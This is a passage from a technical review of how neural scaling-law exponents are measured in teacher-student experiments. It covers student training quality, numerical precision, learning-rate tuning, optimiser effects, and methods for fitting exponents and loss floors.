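4. Repeat the whole procedure 200 times and average again.

Sharma and Kaplan then selected the teacher with the lowest score out of 5,000. This selection takes little compute because it doesn't require training any students. The selected teachers had two hidden layers of 240 units and up to nine inputs. Their students trained for 170,000 steps at a constant batch size of 200. The learning rate fell from 0.01 to 0.001 after 100,000 steps and to 0.0001 after 150,000. With 90 trials, they averaged the losses after dropping the ten worst.

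The slope of k against 1/α_N fell to 4.61, and they concluded that vetting had brought it closer to 4. But the random teachers had up to 19 inputs and the vetted ones only nine, which weakens the comparison. The random teachers' results flatten out mainly above nine inputs. A line through their cross-entropy values for two to nine inputs has a slope of about 4.5, so vetting made no visible difference to the slope over that range. Vetting did not clearly increase the measured dimension either. With nine inputs, it was about 7.9 for a vetted teacher, based on the fitted lines, and 8.08 for the unvetted one.

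The score also measures curvature along only one input at a time, but the exponent depends on how many inputs interact. A teacher that adds up nine one-dimensional curves, one for each input, could therefore have an excellent score even though its inputs don't interact. A better score would check whether the effect of changing one input depends on the values of the others.

### Sums of smaller teachers

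Sums of smaller teachers are the most demanding test of the theory, because they separate the dimension of the data from the number of inputs that interact. Sharma and Kaplan took two vetted teachers, one with three inputs and one with six. Students trained on each separately gave 4/α_N of 3.3 and 4.9, and the measured dimensions were 2.98 and 5.31. They then made larger teachers by giving each part its own inputs and adding the logits. When a sum had several three-input parts, each was a different network, so a student couldn't save parameters by learning one part and reusing it.

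If the total dimension set the exponent, 4/α_N would be 6, 9 and 9 for the three sums. If only the part with the largest dimension matters, 4/α_N should be 3, 3 and 6.

| Teacher | Total inputs | Largest part | Measured d | 4/α_N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 3 | 6 | 3 | 5.52 | 2.46 |
| 3 + 3 + 3 | 9 | 3 | 7.29 | 2.66 |
| 3 + 6 | 9 | 6 | 7.86 | 5.76 |

The measured exponent clearly depends on the dimension of the largest part rather than the total input dimension. For the sum of three parts it is 1.5, more than three times the 0.44 expected for nine dimensions. Individual values still differ from the predictions by up to 20%, which is a fair indication of how precise such measurements are in general. The two sums of three-input teachers had slightly larger exponents than the single three-input teacher, which the theory does not explain.

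The students evidently split the task, though this was not guaranteed. They were ordinary fully connected networks, with nothing in their architecture to separate the inputs into groups. Adding logits also does not make the cross-entropy a sum of separate losses, and Sharma and Kaplan had noted that it was unclear whether a student could still split the task in that case.

*Precision Machine Learning* supports this with a more general kind of structure, formulas built up in steps. At least in the early part of the scaling curves, if each step combines at most two variables, the network's error falls as it would for a two-dimensional problem, however many inputs the formula has. Networks with the formula's structure built into their connections scaled similarly to ordinary dense networks of the same depth, which suggests that the dense networks learned the structure in training.

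The measured dimension in the table is close to the total number of inputs, not the size of the largest part. So an estimate of d from a student's activations can be accurate and still predict the wrong exponent. The discrepancy is easy to explain when the teacher is known, but an experimenter with only the activations and the loss curve would see only that α_N is well above 4/d.

### Other losses and the range of the power law

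When Sharma and Kaplan varied the power p in the loss |error|^p from 1 to 5, with a teacher of dimension about 7, the measured exponents followed the predicted line 2p/d, which rises from about 0.3 to 1.4. The proportionality to p is nearly automatic, because if a larger student reduces its errors by the same factor everywhere, raising the errors to the power p multiplies the exponent by p, whatever caused the improvement. The constant 2/d is more informative, since it requires the typical error to shrink as N^(−2/7). The test might also have failed at large p, where the loss depends mostly on the few inputs with the largest errors. If the errors on those inputs had shrunk more slowly than the rest, the measured exponents would have fallen below the line.

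Sharma and Kaplan also checked, this time without extrapolating, whether the power law covers a wider range of sizes when d is larger. They recorded the size at which the loss of the students with two hidden layers departed from a straight line. Under cross-entropy, this size is about 800 parameters for d = 2 and 6,200 for d = 14 in their fit, an increase of about 19% for each extra dimension. Under squared error, the increase is about 22%.

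The growth is exponential in d, as predicted, but its meaning is doubtful. With a noiseless teacher, the power law should continue until the students approach the teacher's size. The lines ended because training failed, so the data measure where Adam stopped finding good weights. Deeper students followed the power law to larger sizes and lower losses, which also suggests that optimisation was the limit.

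### The dataset-size version

Bahri and colleagues kept the random teacher and uniform inputs but made the student larger than the teacher instead of smaller. Their teachers had two hidden layers of 96 units, or roughly 10,000 parameters, and their students had two of 192, or nearly 40,000. The task is therefore realisable, and the student is large compared with most datasets a scan would use.

They varied the number of inputs d from 2 to 9. For each experiment, they generated one large training set, took smaller subsets from it, and tested all students on the same fixed set of inputs. They trained with squared error and Adam for 40,000 steps at every dataset size, using batches of 64 and a cosine schedule that gradually lowers the learning rate from a maximum of 0.003. A student therefore processes 2.56 million examples, which is 2,560 passes through a dataset of 1,000. They recorded the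 loss with early stopping, at the point in training where the test loss was lowest.

They repeated everything with eight random seeds. Within each seed, they kept the teacher and the student's starting weights the same across dataset sizes, which reduced noise because points on the same curve differed only in the data. They averaged the logarithm of the loss over the seeds, rather than the loss itself, so that one bad run had less influence.

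For these inputs, the prediction α_D ≈ 4/d falls from 2 at d = 2 to 0.44 at d = 9. Bahri and colleagues found that the measured exponents followed it closely and that other network sizes gave similar results. They used the number of inputs as d instead of estimating d from activations, because Sharma and Kaplan's estimates had been close to the number of inputs. That is reasonable up to nine inputs but would not be at 19, where the estimate was below 14.

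The proven theorem guarantees only an exponent of 1/d, but the experiment suggests that trained networks do join the training examples with accurate straight lines. To examine this directly, the researchers used four inputs, picked two training examples, and followed the teacher and four students along the straight line between them. All the students matched the teacher at the two ends, and they matched it better in between as their training sets grew.

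The same set-up can produce the variance-limited regime. Bahri and colleagues found an exponent for dataset size close to 1 when they reduced the hidden layers to 16 units, leaving a few hundred parameters, and raised the learning rate. To measure 4/d, an experimenter therefore has to confirm that the student is large enough, for example by doubling its width and checking that the exponent stays the same.

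### Later tests

Bahri and colleagues also repeated the model-size experiment, using one random teacher for each number of inputs and averaging 15 runs. The exponents again agreed closely with 4/d, so the result does not depend on one piece of code or one training schedule. But this isn't an independent replication, because Sharma and Kaplan took part.

*Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* provides a test from outside that group, replacing the random teacher with a formula from particle physics. The networks learned the squared amplitude, which determines how likely a particular collision outcome is. The main example is a quark and an antiquark producing a top quark, its antiparticle and a Higgs boson. The labels contain almost no noise, and the dimension is known exactly from physics. It is 3n_f − 4 for n_f outgoing particles, which is 5 here. TwoNN recovered this value from networks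 with at least 10,000 parameters.

With d = 5, the theory predicts exponents of at least 0.8. The measured α_D was between 1.7 and 1.9 for networks of 100 to a million parameters. The measured α_N rose from 0.6 with 100 training examples to 1.0 with 10,000 and 1.85 with 100,000. The value of 0.6 is below the bound, and the paper attributes this to the lack of data, which stopped the loss from falling after a short range of network sizes. Online training avoids this problem.

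With ample data, the bound holds, but α_N is more than twice 4/d. Estimating the dimension from the exponent for the largest network would give 4/1.93, or about 2, although the problem has five dimensions. A formula from physics has much more structure than a random network, and student networks can evidently exploit it. The original experiments therefore agreed closely with 4/d partly because they used random teachers, which have little structure to exploit.

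## Training the students well enough

The prediction α_N ≈ 4/d describes the best student of each size, which training may not find. *Precision Machine Learning* divides a trained network's loss into parts. The architecture error is the lowest loss that any choice of weights could achieve, and the optimisation error is the extra loss left when training does not find those weights. The other parts come from a finite training set, which online training avoids. Counting cells predicts only the architecture error, but with online training the experimenter measures the sum of the architecture and optimisation errors.

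Incomplete training changes the measured exponent when the ratio of trained loss to best loss depends on student size. If every student ends 20% above its best loss, the line on the log-log plot moves up but keeps its slope. If the ratio instead grows with student size N as N^δ, the measured exponent is α_N − δ. With ten inputs, the predicted exponent is 0.4. If the smallest student reaches its best loss and a student ten times larger ends 20% above its best loss, δ is about 0.08 and the measured exponent is 0.32. The experimenter would then infer a dimension of 12.5 instead of 10, from an error that is hard to see on a logarithmic plot.

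### Signs of an unfinished run

The clearest sign of undertraining is a loss curve that flattens at large N. The kernel regime shows why, because there gradient descent learns each feature at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue. If the k-th eigenvalue is proportional to k^(−q), gradient descent learns roughly the first T^(1/q) features in T steps, and the loss comes from the rest. Lavie, Lauditi and Pehlevan (2026) derive the exponent in training time this way in *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling*. A student with N parameters can represent about N features, so once N exceeds T^(1/q), the extra capacity goes unused and the loss stops depending on N. To avoid this, T has to grow in proportion to N^q. For q = 2, a student ten times larger needs a hundred times as many steps.

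Training for longer also raises the exponent fitted over the same range of sizes, because it moves the flat part of the curve to larger N. If doubling the number of steps leaves the exponent unchanged, the students are probably about as good as that optimiser can make them, though a better optimiser might still improve them.

A wide spread in loss between random seeds is a third warning sign. Runs that all came close to the best loss would agree with one another, so at least some must have fallen short. Dropping the worst trial, as Sharma and Kaplan did, deals with an occasional failure but doesn't help if every large student falls short.

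A smooth curve can pass all of these checks and still measure the wrong thing. *Precision Machine Learning* gives an example with the formula x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃. Four hidden units with a smooth activation function can multiply two numbers as accurately as desired, so the architecture error is practically zero for networks with 12 or more hidden units. The loss of the trained networks still fell smoothly as they grew beyond that width, and their error never came within ten orders of magnitude of the limit of 64-bit arithmetic. The curve showed only that larger networks were easier to train, but someone who did not know the formula could have fitted an exponent to it and converted that exponent into a dimension.

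Any function of one input made of straight pieces with m corners is a weighted sum of m ReLU units plus a straight line, so a ReLU network can always match a method that joins the data points with straight lines. The trained networks did worse than this method on problems with one or two inputs. For one input, the whole shortfall must be optimisation error. An experimenter working with few inputs can therefore compare students with straight-line interpolation to see how much of the loss comes from optimisation.

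### How low the loss can go

Sharma and Kaplan suspected that either optimisation or numerical precision ended the power laws in their students. Separating the two is useful because they have different remedies.

A 32-bit number carries about seven significant digits and a 64-bit number about sixteen. If the outputs are close to 1 in size, 32-bit rounding limits the typical error to about 10⁻⁷ and the squared error to about 10⁻¹⁴. Sharma and Kaplan's losses were far higher. Rounding affects cross-entropy at much higher excess losses, because the excess is a small difference between two much larger numbers. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so an excess of 10⁻⁶ spans only 17 steps. At about this level, the students with two inputs fell short of the prediction under cross-entropy but not under squared error. This only suggests that rounding was the cause, since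 rounding errors partly cancel when averaged over many test inputs. Computing the excess directly from the differences in probability, in 64-bit arithmetic, would show whether it was.

Optimisation usually limits accuracy more than numerical precision does. *Comparison of neural and spline representations for physics-informed learning* (2026) trained networks to solve a differential equation in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. The 64-bit networks had errors about ten times lower, but widening their layers from 32 to 64 units still helped only slightly. *An Optimisation Framework for the Well-Conditioned Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) used a better optimiser and got relative errors between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit arithmetic, which is close to the rounding limit, so ordinary training evidently stops long before reaching that limit.

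*Precision Machine Learning* used a small teacher-student run to examine why progress with Adam slows. The teacher's hidden layers had three units each, and the student's had 40. After 30,000 steps of Adam, the loss was very steep in a few directions of weight space and almost flat in all the others, like a long, narrow canyon. The gradient pointed mostly at the canyon's walls, so Adam tends to bounce from side to side instead of moving along the floor, as further progress requires.

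BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature in every direction, works better on this shape. On functions of one variable it reached a typical error of about 10⁻⁷. Boosting, which trains a second network on the first one's errors, lowered the error by another five or six orders of magnitude, and the best runs reached 10⁻¹⁴. But the improvement shrinks quickly as the number of inputs grows. On the formula with six inputs, BFGS and boosting together lowered the error only from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴.

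Wang and Lai (2023), in *Multi-stage Neural Networks*, developed the second-network idea further. When they trained a single small network on a smooth curve, the error stopped falling at about 10⁻⁴, and a larger network, more data or a different optimiser did not lower it. A scan over network sizes at this plateau would give an exponent of zero, whatever the dimension. The remaining error was a rapidly oscillating function, which standard networks learn slowly. Wang and Lai rescaled it to ordinary size and trained a second network on it, with larger initial weights in the first layer to help fit the oscillations. Two networks with about 2,400 weights in total reached the limit of 32-bit precision, while the error of a single network with about 2,700 weights stayed far above it. With 64-bit arithmetic and four stages, the error fell to about 10⁻¹⁶.

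*Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (2025) combined several stages of training with a full Gauss-Newton optimiser, which uses a matrix with one row and one column for every weight. This matrix is too large for most neural networks, but it is feasible for those with thousands to tens of thousands of weights, such as the students in the random-teacher experiments. Training just the largest student this way would show how far Adam left it from the best loss. Such optimisers need more precise arithmetic. *Preconditioning and Numerical Stability in Neural Network Training for Parametric PDEs* (2026) found that moving from 32 to 64 bits made a large difference to two curvature-based optimisers and little difference to Adam.

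Random batches are another obstacle. A student smaller than its teacher can't fit every example, so the gradient varies from batch to batch, and near the minimum this noise hides the true gradient. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) identified this noise as the main bottleneck in training networks to very low error. It measured the noise by the cosine similarity between gradients from different batches, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when noise dominates. Lowering the learning rate when the similarity fell and averaging the updates brought some networks close to the rounding limit. Sharma and Kaplan's schedule is meant to reduce the same noise without measuring it.

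### Tuning the learning rate at every size

The best learning rate depends on the size of the student and the length of the run. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for high-energy physicists, demonstrates the effect of ignoring this, using a fixed random teacher, students of increasing width and a fresh batch at every step. The labels contain noise with variance 0.01, so the irreducible loss is exactly 0.01 and can be subtracted.

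The guide runs the same grid of student widths and dataset sizes twice. When the learning rate is tuned separately for each cell, the excess loss follows a power law. When every cell uses the learning rate that was best for the smallest runs, the excess loss leaves the power law and turns upward, both as the data grow at fixed width and as the students grow with fixed data. The fixed learning rate does more damage at larger scales, so it biases the exponent and can hide the scaling altogether. A learning rate that was equally inefficient at every scale would shift the whole line without changing its slope.

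Label noise is a likely reason that the best learning rate depends on the length of the run. Goldt and colleagues found that label noise leaves a residual error proportional to the learning rate. This error is small compared with what the student has yet to learn in a short run, so a high learning rate is best, but it dominates in a long run, where a lower rate would do better.

The guide repeated the comparison on simulated particle jets, using small networks that sort compressed descriptions of the jets into ten classes. The gap between tuned and untuned runs again grew towards both the large-data and the large-width ends of the grid. A scaling law fitted to the untuned grid had an irreducible loss higher than the lowest loss measured, which is impossible.

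Tuning every run separately takes a lot of compute, but the best learning rate changes predictably. For the guide's jet classifier, a transformer, it fell as the number of examples to the power −0.17 when the batch size was fixed, so a thousand times more data needed a learning rate about three times lower. μP largely removes the dependence on width by scaling the initial weights and each layer's learning rate so that one training step changes the layer's output by about the same amount at any width. The experimenter can then tune a small student and use the same learning rate for wider ones. Sharma and Kaplan needed only one learning rate, but most of their students differed in width by less than a factor of four.

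*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics* (2025) describes a check that needs no extra runs. It divides each student's loss and training compute by their final values and plots the loss curves together. The curves for different sizes lie on top of one another when the settings are well scaled and separate when they are badly scaled.

### Does the optimiser change the exponent?

Ramani and Jain (2026) argue in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* that the choice of optimiser affects the exponent as well as the level of the loss. If so, an α_N measured in a teacher-student experiment would depend on both the task and the optimiser.

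Ramani and Jain used random-feature students, which have N hidden ReLU units with fixed random weights and train only the weighted sum of their outputs. The teacher was a sum of 100 such units, with the weight on the k-th falling as k^(−1/2). The inputs had 1,000 coordinates, and the variance of the i-th was proportional to i^(−(1+s)), so a larger spectral exponent s concentrates the variation in fewer directions. They take s ≈ 1 to be typical of language. They varied s from 0.25 to 2 and N from 25 to 5,000, with ten seeds each, and fitted exponents to the five sizes from 200 upwards.

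The five optimisers differ in how they rescale the gradient. Plain gradient descent uses it unchanged. A diagonal method, which stands in for Adam, rescales each weight separately. Sign descent keeps only the sign of each component. The full natural gradient uses a matrix to make every direction learn at the same speed. The matrix-sign method, which stands in for Muon, a recent optimiser for language models, also uses a matrix but only partly evens out the speeds.

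The four iterative methods had 2,000 steps. The natural gradient had no step limit, because for a student of this kind one full step lands on the best weights, and Ramani and Jain computed those directly. At s = 1.0, the exponent was 0.118 for gradient descent, 0.163 for the diagonal method, 0.308 for the matrix-sign method and 0.314 for the natural gradient. Sign descent gave 0.079 with an uncertainty of 0.192, so its result means little. The difference between gradient descent and the natural gradient widened as the spectrum got steeper, up to s = 1.5:

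| Spectral exponent s | Gradient descent | Natural gradient | Directions gradient descent can learn in 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.296 | 0.351 | about 600 |
| 0.5 | 0.257 | 0.363 | about 210 |
| 1.0 | 0.118 | 0.314 | about 55 |
| 1.5 | 0.043 | 0.257 | about 25 |
| 2.0 | 0.014 | 0.205 | about 14 |

The last column is an estimate from their step size. Assuming, as they do, that the features inherit the spectrum of the inputs, the error in direction i shrinks by a factor of about exp(−3,000/i^(1+s)) over 2,000 steps. Gradient descent can therefore learn only a limited number of directions in that time, however large the student. When that number is 14, students with 200 and 5,000 features end up with almost the same loss, and the exponent is close to zero.

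The gap between the gradient descent and natural gradient exponents is entirely due to unfinished training. Ramani and Jain measured how far each optimiser's loss was above the best possible loss for the same student, which is the loss the natural gradient computes. The difference between the two exponents is therefore, by definition, the rate at which gradient descent's loss grows relative to the best loss as N increases. At s = 1.0 and N = 5,000, gradient descent's loss was about 86% above the best loss. If it was close to the best loss at N = 200, this would lower the exponent by log 1.86 / log 25 = 0.193, close to the measured difference of 0.196.

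Ramani and Jain concede that part of the advantage comes from the limited number of steps, but maintain that the optimiser also changes the asymptotic relationship between N and the loss. It can't do so in this model, because the loss has a single lowest value for each student, which gradient descent would reach with enough steps. Their main counterargument is that the matrix-sign method also took 2,000 steps and almost matched the direct solution. By the same estimate, however, that method can learn about 3,000 directions at s = 1.0, more than the inputs have, so it had practically finished. The ordering held when they repeated the experiment with 5,000 inputs and with a steeper teacher, but neither check changed the number of steps.

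There were already signs of the problem in the fits, where the curves bent away from a straight line. The line explained 99.6% of the variation in log loss for the natural gradient at s = 1.0, but 81% for gradient descent and 25% at s = 2.0.

An exponent measured at a fixed number of steps may still be useful to someone training under a budget. Lavie and colleagues analysed a similar random-feature model with updates of constant length, a simple version of what Adam and Muon do. When r is below 1, these updates raise the exponent in training time from r to 2r/(1 − r), so a loss that fell as t^(−0.5) falls as t^(−2) until the growing effective learning rate makes training unstable. The exponents for width and data stay the same, so in this model a better optimiser changes how fast the student approaches its limit but not how that limit depends on size.

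Large language models show no sign of an exponent gap between optimisers as large as 0.2. If one optimiser had a higher exponent, its advantage would grow with model size. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW, the standard variant of Adam, with ten alternatives. AdamW needed 1.4 times as much data as the best of these, including Muon and a related method called SOAP, at 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as much at 1.2 billion. The loss of language models falls with compute with an exponent that may be as low as 0.05, so this change corresponds to an exponent difference of about 0.005, in AdamW's favour.

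Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspect that the shrinking advantage comes from tuning. Wen and colleagues tuned models of up to about half a billion parameters directly but extrapolated the settings for the largest models. When Qiu and colleagues scaled the learning rate and weight decay by rules derived for each optimiser, the advantage stayed near 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong scaling, it vanished rapidly. A constant advantage lowers the scaling line without changing its slope. The losses in *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) are consistent with this. Between 124 and 760 million parameters, their slopes work out at 0.093 for AdamW and SOAP and 0.092 for Muon, without subtracting the irreducible loss. Khona, Vavre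 and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, still found an advantage for SOAP and Muon at several billion parameters.

Ramani and Jain accept that the effect may shrink with scale, possibly to zero, and suggest that feature learning evens out the learning speeds without help from the optimiser. In a teacher-student experiment, if two optimisers give different exponents for the same students, at least one has not finished training them, and the one with the lower losses is closer to what the theory describes.

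### A short checklist

1. Retune the learning rate at each size. If that is too expensive, tune it for the smallest and largest students, and use μP for the sizes in between.
2. Double the number of steps and fit the exponent again. This needs new runs with the whole schedule stretched, because Wen and colleagues found that optimisers can change places while the learning rate decays, so a checkpoint from the middle of a run is no substitute for a shorter run.
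3. Check the precision by repeating the largest student in 64-bit arithmetic. Under cross-entropy, compute the excess loss directly.
4. Report the spread over seeds at every size, including any runs left out of the fit. The error bar on a fitted slope assumes that the points lie on a line, and it can look small when all the large students have fallen short by a similar amount.

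## Fitting the exponent

Training produces one loss for each combination of student size and random seed. To estimate an exponent from these losses, the experimenter combines the runs at each size, chooses a range of sizes, fits a curve and estimates the error. All of these choices can change the result, yet more than half of the papers analysed in *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law research, gave little or no information about how they fitted their curves.

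### From runs to points

Losses from different seeds should be averaged on a log scale, because the line is fitted to log L. If nine runs reach a loss of 0.01 and a tenth gets stuck at 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.019. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.0126, so the stuck run raises the average less.

Averaging suits repeated runs of one recipe, but when students of the same size differ in depth or training settings, the experimenter should keep the best recipe. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) derives that when M recipes are chosen by random search, the expected gap between the best loss found and the best possible loss shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where γ is the number of independent directions in which the settings matter. Other things being equal, 100 runs with γ = 2 get as close as 14 runs with γ = 1 or 858 with γ = 3. In the paper's language models,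 γ fell towards 1 as the models grew. Using the same number of runs at every size therefore leaves the smallest models furthest from their best loss, which makes the fitted line too steep.

Choosing the lowest of many measured losses also favours runs that scored well on the test set by chance. The experimenter can easily remove this bias by using the teacher to label new inputs and measuring the chosen students again on them.

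Counting idle parameters distorts the slope, as the weights on dead inputs did for Sharma and Kaplan. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) analyses a count that is too high by a fixed number c, which bends the line. If the loss follows a power law in the number of useful parameters N with exponent α, the slope against the inflated count N + c is α(1 + c/N). When c is half the useful parameters of the smallest student, the line starts 50% too steep and approaches the right slope only at large N.

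### Choosing the range

A power law usually holds over only part of the measured range. To choose that part without judging the plot by eye, Sharma and Kaplan fitted a circle to the points for the three smallest students on the log-log plot, then the four smallest, and so on, and recorded each radius. A straight line is a circle of infinite radius, so the set whose circle has the largest radius is the straightest. They fitted a line to those points by least squares, assuming that the error in log L was the same at every size.

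The rule can end the range too early if noise happens to put three points almost exactly in line, which gives a huge radius. Requiring at least five points would make this less likely. The rule also never drops points at the small end, where students often depart from the power law. Ramani and Jain left out their three smallest sizes for this reason.

Fitting over several ranges is necessary whatever rule is used to choose the range. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that their fitted parameters were sensitive to the range in nearly every case, and their confidence intervals do not include this uncertainty. Refitting without the smallest size, and again without the largest, takes seconds and shows how much the exponent changes.

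### What a floor does to the slope

Suppose the true law is L = 0.1 + 10 · N^(−0.5), and there is no noise at all:

| N | Loss L | Loss above the floor | Exponent between this size and the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 0.416 | 0.316 | |
| 10⁴ | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.32 |
| 10⁵ | 0.132 | 0.032 | 0.18 |
| 10⁶ | 0.110 | 0.010 | 0.08 |

A least-squares line through the four points on the log-log plot gives an exponent of 0.19, but the true exponent is 0.5. The line explains 93% of the variation in log L, so the fit looks reasonable. Using the fitted exponent in d = 4/α_N gives a dimension of 21 instead of 8. Extrapolated to a billion parameters, the line predicts a loss of 0.026, about a quarter of the lowest possible loss.

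Sharma and Kaplan's circle rule does not help here. The curve flattens as it approaches the floor, so the circle's radius grows from about 8 for the first three points to nearly 9 for all four, and the rule therefore keeps every point.

Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving out the irreducible loss can easily understate exponents by more than a factor of two. When they refitted the losses of six Pythia language models, which differ in size but share the same training data, adding a constant for this loss nearly doubled the exponent and reduced the mean squared error of the fit by almost a factor of ten. They expect that a constant would similarly raise the exponent of 0.07 that earlier researchers reported for language models without one. Doubling the similar value of 0.076 would halve the dimension it implies, from at least 53 to at least 26.

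Subtracting a guessed floor and then fitting a line is also risky. In the worked example, a floor of 0.095 instead of 0.1 gives an exponent of 0.44, and a floor of 0.105 gives 0.59. The error in the exponent comes from the largest student, whose loss is only 0.01 above the floor, so a 0.005 error in the floor changes that distance by half. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) reports the same sensitivity in language models, where changing the assumed floor mainly rescaled the model-size exponent.

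### Fitting the floor

The alternative is to fit the floor together with the exponent. Three sizes are the minimum, and if each is r times the one before, the floor cancels out:

(L₁ − L₂) / (L₂ − L₃) = r^(α_N).

For the first three losses in the table, the ratio of successive differences is 0.2162/0.0684 = 3.16, which is 10^0.5, so the exponent is 0.5. The last three losses also give 0.5, but only because they are exact. A 2% error in the largest student's loss would change this second estimate to 0.55 if the loss were too high, or 0.46 if it were too low.

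With more sizes, the experimenter can scan possible floors. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simple version with 400 candidates. For each candidate, it subtracts the floor, fits a straight line to the logarithms and records the error. It keeps the candidate with the smallest error. On synthetic curves with known exponents, the method recovered the exponent to within 0.015.

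The whole scan is worth examining because many floors may fit almost equally well. Over a limited range, a high floor with a large exponent looks much like a low floor with a small one. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found two curves that fit synthetic data with errors within 1% of the minimum. Extrapolated to 300 times the measured range, the curves differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

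They also examined the standard method for fitting formulas with several parameters, which starts a local optimiser from each point on a coarse grid and keeps the best result. On four published sets of language-model runs, its fitting error was 2% to 180% above the true minimum. Other curves that fitted at least as well gave estimates of the compute needed for a target loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Mlodozeniec and Frei propose an algorithm that discards regions of parameter values that provably cannot contain a good fit, then reports the range of predictions from the remaining ones.

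### Why a teacher helps

With a teacher, the experimenter knows the loss floor and doesn't have to fit it. Under squared error, the floor is the variance of the label noise, or zero if there is none. Under cross-entropy, it is the average entropy of the teacher's probabilities. Computing that entropy and the student's cross-entropy on the same test inputs gives a less noisy estimate of the excess loss, because the random choice of inputs affects both in nearly the same way.

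The exponent can be estimated much more precisely when the floor is known, and more precisely still when the floor is zero. With four sizes from 10³ to 10⁶ and a random error of 2% in each loss, the standard error of the exponent in the worked example is about 0.025 if the floor has to be fitted and about 0.014 if it is known. For a pure power law with a floor of zero, the standard error is about 0.004.

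The loss floor can be estimated even when the teacher's outputs are complicated. Barkeshli and colleagues used small language models as teachers in some experiments. They considered the entropy of the teachers' sequences infeasible to compute and used the smallest fitted constant instead. But a sequence's probability under the teacher is the product of the teacher's next-word probabilities, so averaging the negative logarithm of that probability over sampled sequences would estimate the entropy directly.

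The known floor is the loss in the limit of both unlimited data and unlimited student size. If every student trains on the same D examples, the curve in N levels off higher, at the loss of a very large student trained on D examples. The experimenter has to fit that constant or, better, increase D until the difference from the known floor is negligible. With fresh data and a noiseless teacher, a fitted constant clearly above zero usually means that the large students have not finished training, and including the constant in the fit would hide this problem.

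### Other curves and joint formulas

A plot that looks straight does not prove that the scaling follows a power law. To test for one, Barkeshli and colleagues also fitted an exponential, a + b·e^(−cN), which has the same number of parameters as a power law with a floor. Across the datasets for which they list both errors, the exponential's mean squared error was 6 to 56 times larger than the power law's for model size and about 6 to 390 times larger for dataset size.

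Comparing a power law with an exponential is a weak test. On a logarithmic axis, almost all of the exponential's fall occurs within one or two factors of ten, so it can hardly match a loss that declines gradually over several. A sum of two power laws would be a harder test, and a more relevant one if the effective dimension changes with scale.

The error measure also affects the fit. Barkeshli and colleagues applied a Huber loss, which penalises large misfits less severely than squaring does, to the losses themselves. That works when the losses differ little, as in language modelling. With a noiseless teacher, however, the loss can fall by several powers of ten. A 1% misfit at the smallest student can then exceed the entire loss of the largest, so the fit ignores the largest students, which matter most. Fitting the logarithms of the losses makes a 1% misfit count equally at every size.

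Researchers who vary N and D together often fit one formula to all the runs:

L(N, D) = L∞ + A · N^(−α_N) + B · D^(−α_D).

The joint formula, which DeepMind's Chinchilla study of language models made popular, assumes that α_D is the same for every model size N and α_N the same for every dataset size D. Barkeshli and colleagues checked the first assumption by fitting a separate curve in D for each model size in the Chinchilla data. The exponent α_D ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, while the joint formula gave a single value of 0.37. The mean squared error was 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ for the separate curves and 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ for the joint formula, but the separate curves have far more parameters and would fit better even if the assumption were true. A test on runs held out of the fit gives stronger evidence against the joint formula. A small neural network trained to predict the loss from N and D had about half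 the formula's error on those runs.

The move from the resolution-limited to the variance-limited regime would produce such variation, because the exponent changes from about 4/d to 1. A formula with one α_D can't represent both exponents, so the separate fits are the better choice in a teacher-student experiment. With them, the experimenter can see whether the exponent settles as the other quantity grows, and can compare the settled value with 4/d.

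### Three ways to analyse a grid of runs

*How to scale your HEP ML models* uses its noisy random teacher, with a loss floor of 0.01, to compare three ways of analysing a grid of N and D values. All three are designed to find the compute-optimal frontier, the lowest loss reachable for each amount of training compute C. C is roughly proportional to N · D.

1. **Training curves.** Train each student size with several amounts of data and plot loss against compute. Small students win when compute is scarce and larger ones take over later. The lower edge of all the curves is the frontier.
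2. **Fixed-compute sweeps.** Choose a compute budget, train students of different sizes with whatever amount of data uses up the budget, and find the size with the lowest loss. Repeat for other budgets and connect the minima.
3. **A joint fit.** Fit the formula for L(N, D) to every run, and calculate the frontier from it.

On the synthetic problem, all three methods gave a best student size and a best amount of data that each grow roughly as √C, but their results for the loss differed. A power law plus a constant, fitted to the last part of the frontier, gave a floor of 0.0101. The joint fit gave 0.011 and ran below the measured frontier at intermediate compute, because one set of exponents could not match both the steep early descent and the later power law. The guide therefore recommends fitting the frontier directly.

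In the synthetic problem, a pure power law fitted the frontier through the middle of the range with no detectable bend, and curvature appeared only very close to the floor. A straight plot is therefore good evidence that the floor has little effect on the slope within the measured range, but it doesn't show how much further the line will continue.

Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) make nearly the opposite recommendation in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*. They tested fixed-compute sweeps on noise-free losses calculated from the joint formula. The usual way to find the minimum of each sweep is to fit a parabola to loss against log N, but the true curve is lopsided when α_N and α_D differ, so the parabola's lowest point is slightly off. With exponents from the Chinchilla study, the error in the estimated optimal amount of data was 0.3% when the sweep covered a factor of two either side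 of the optimum and 5.1% when it covered a factor of 16. The error was the same at every budget, so the growth exponents were still correct. If the sweeps drifted off centre as the budget grew, the growth exponents were wrong too.

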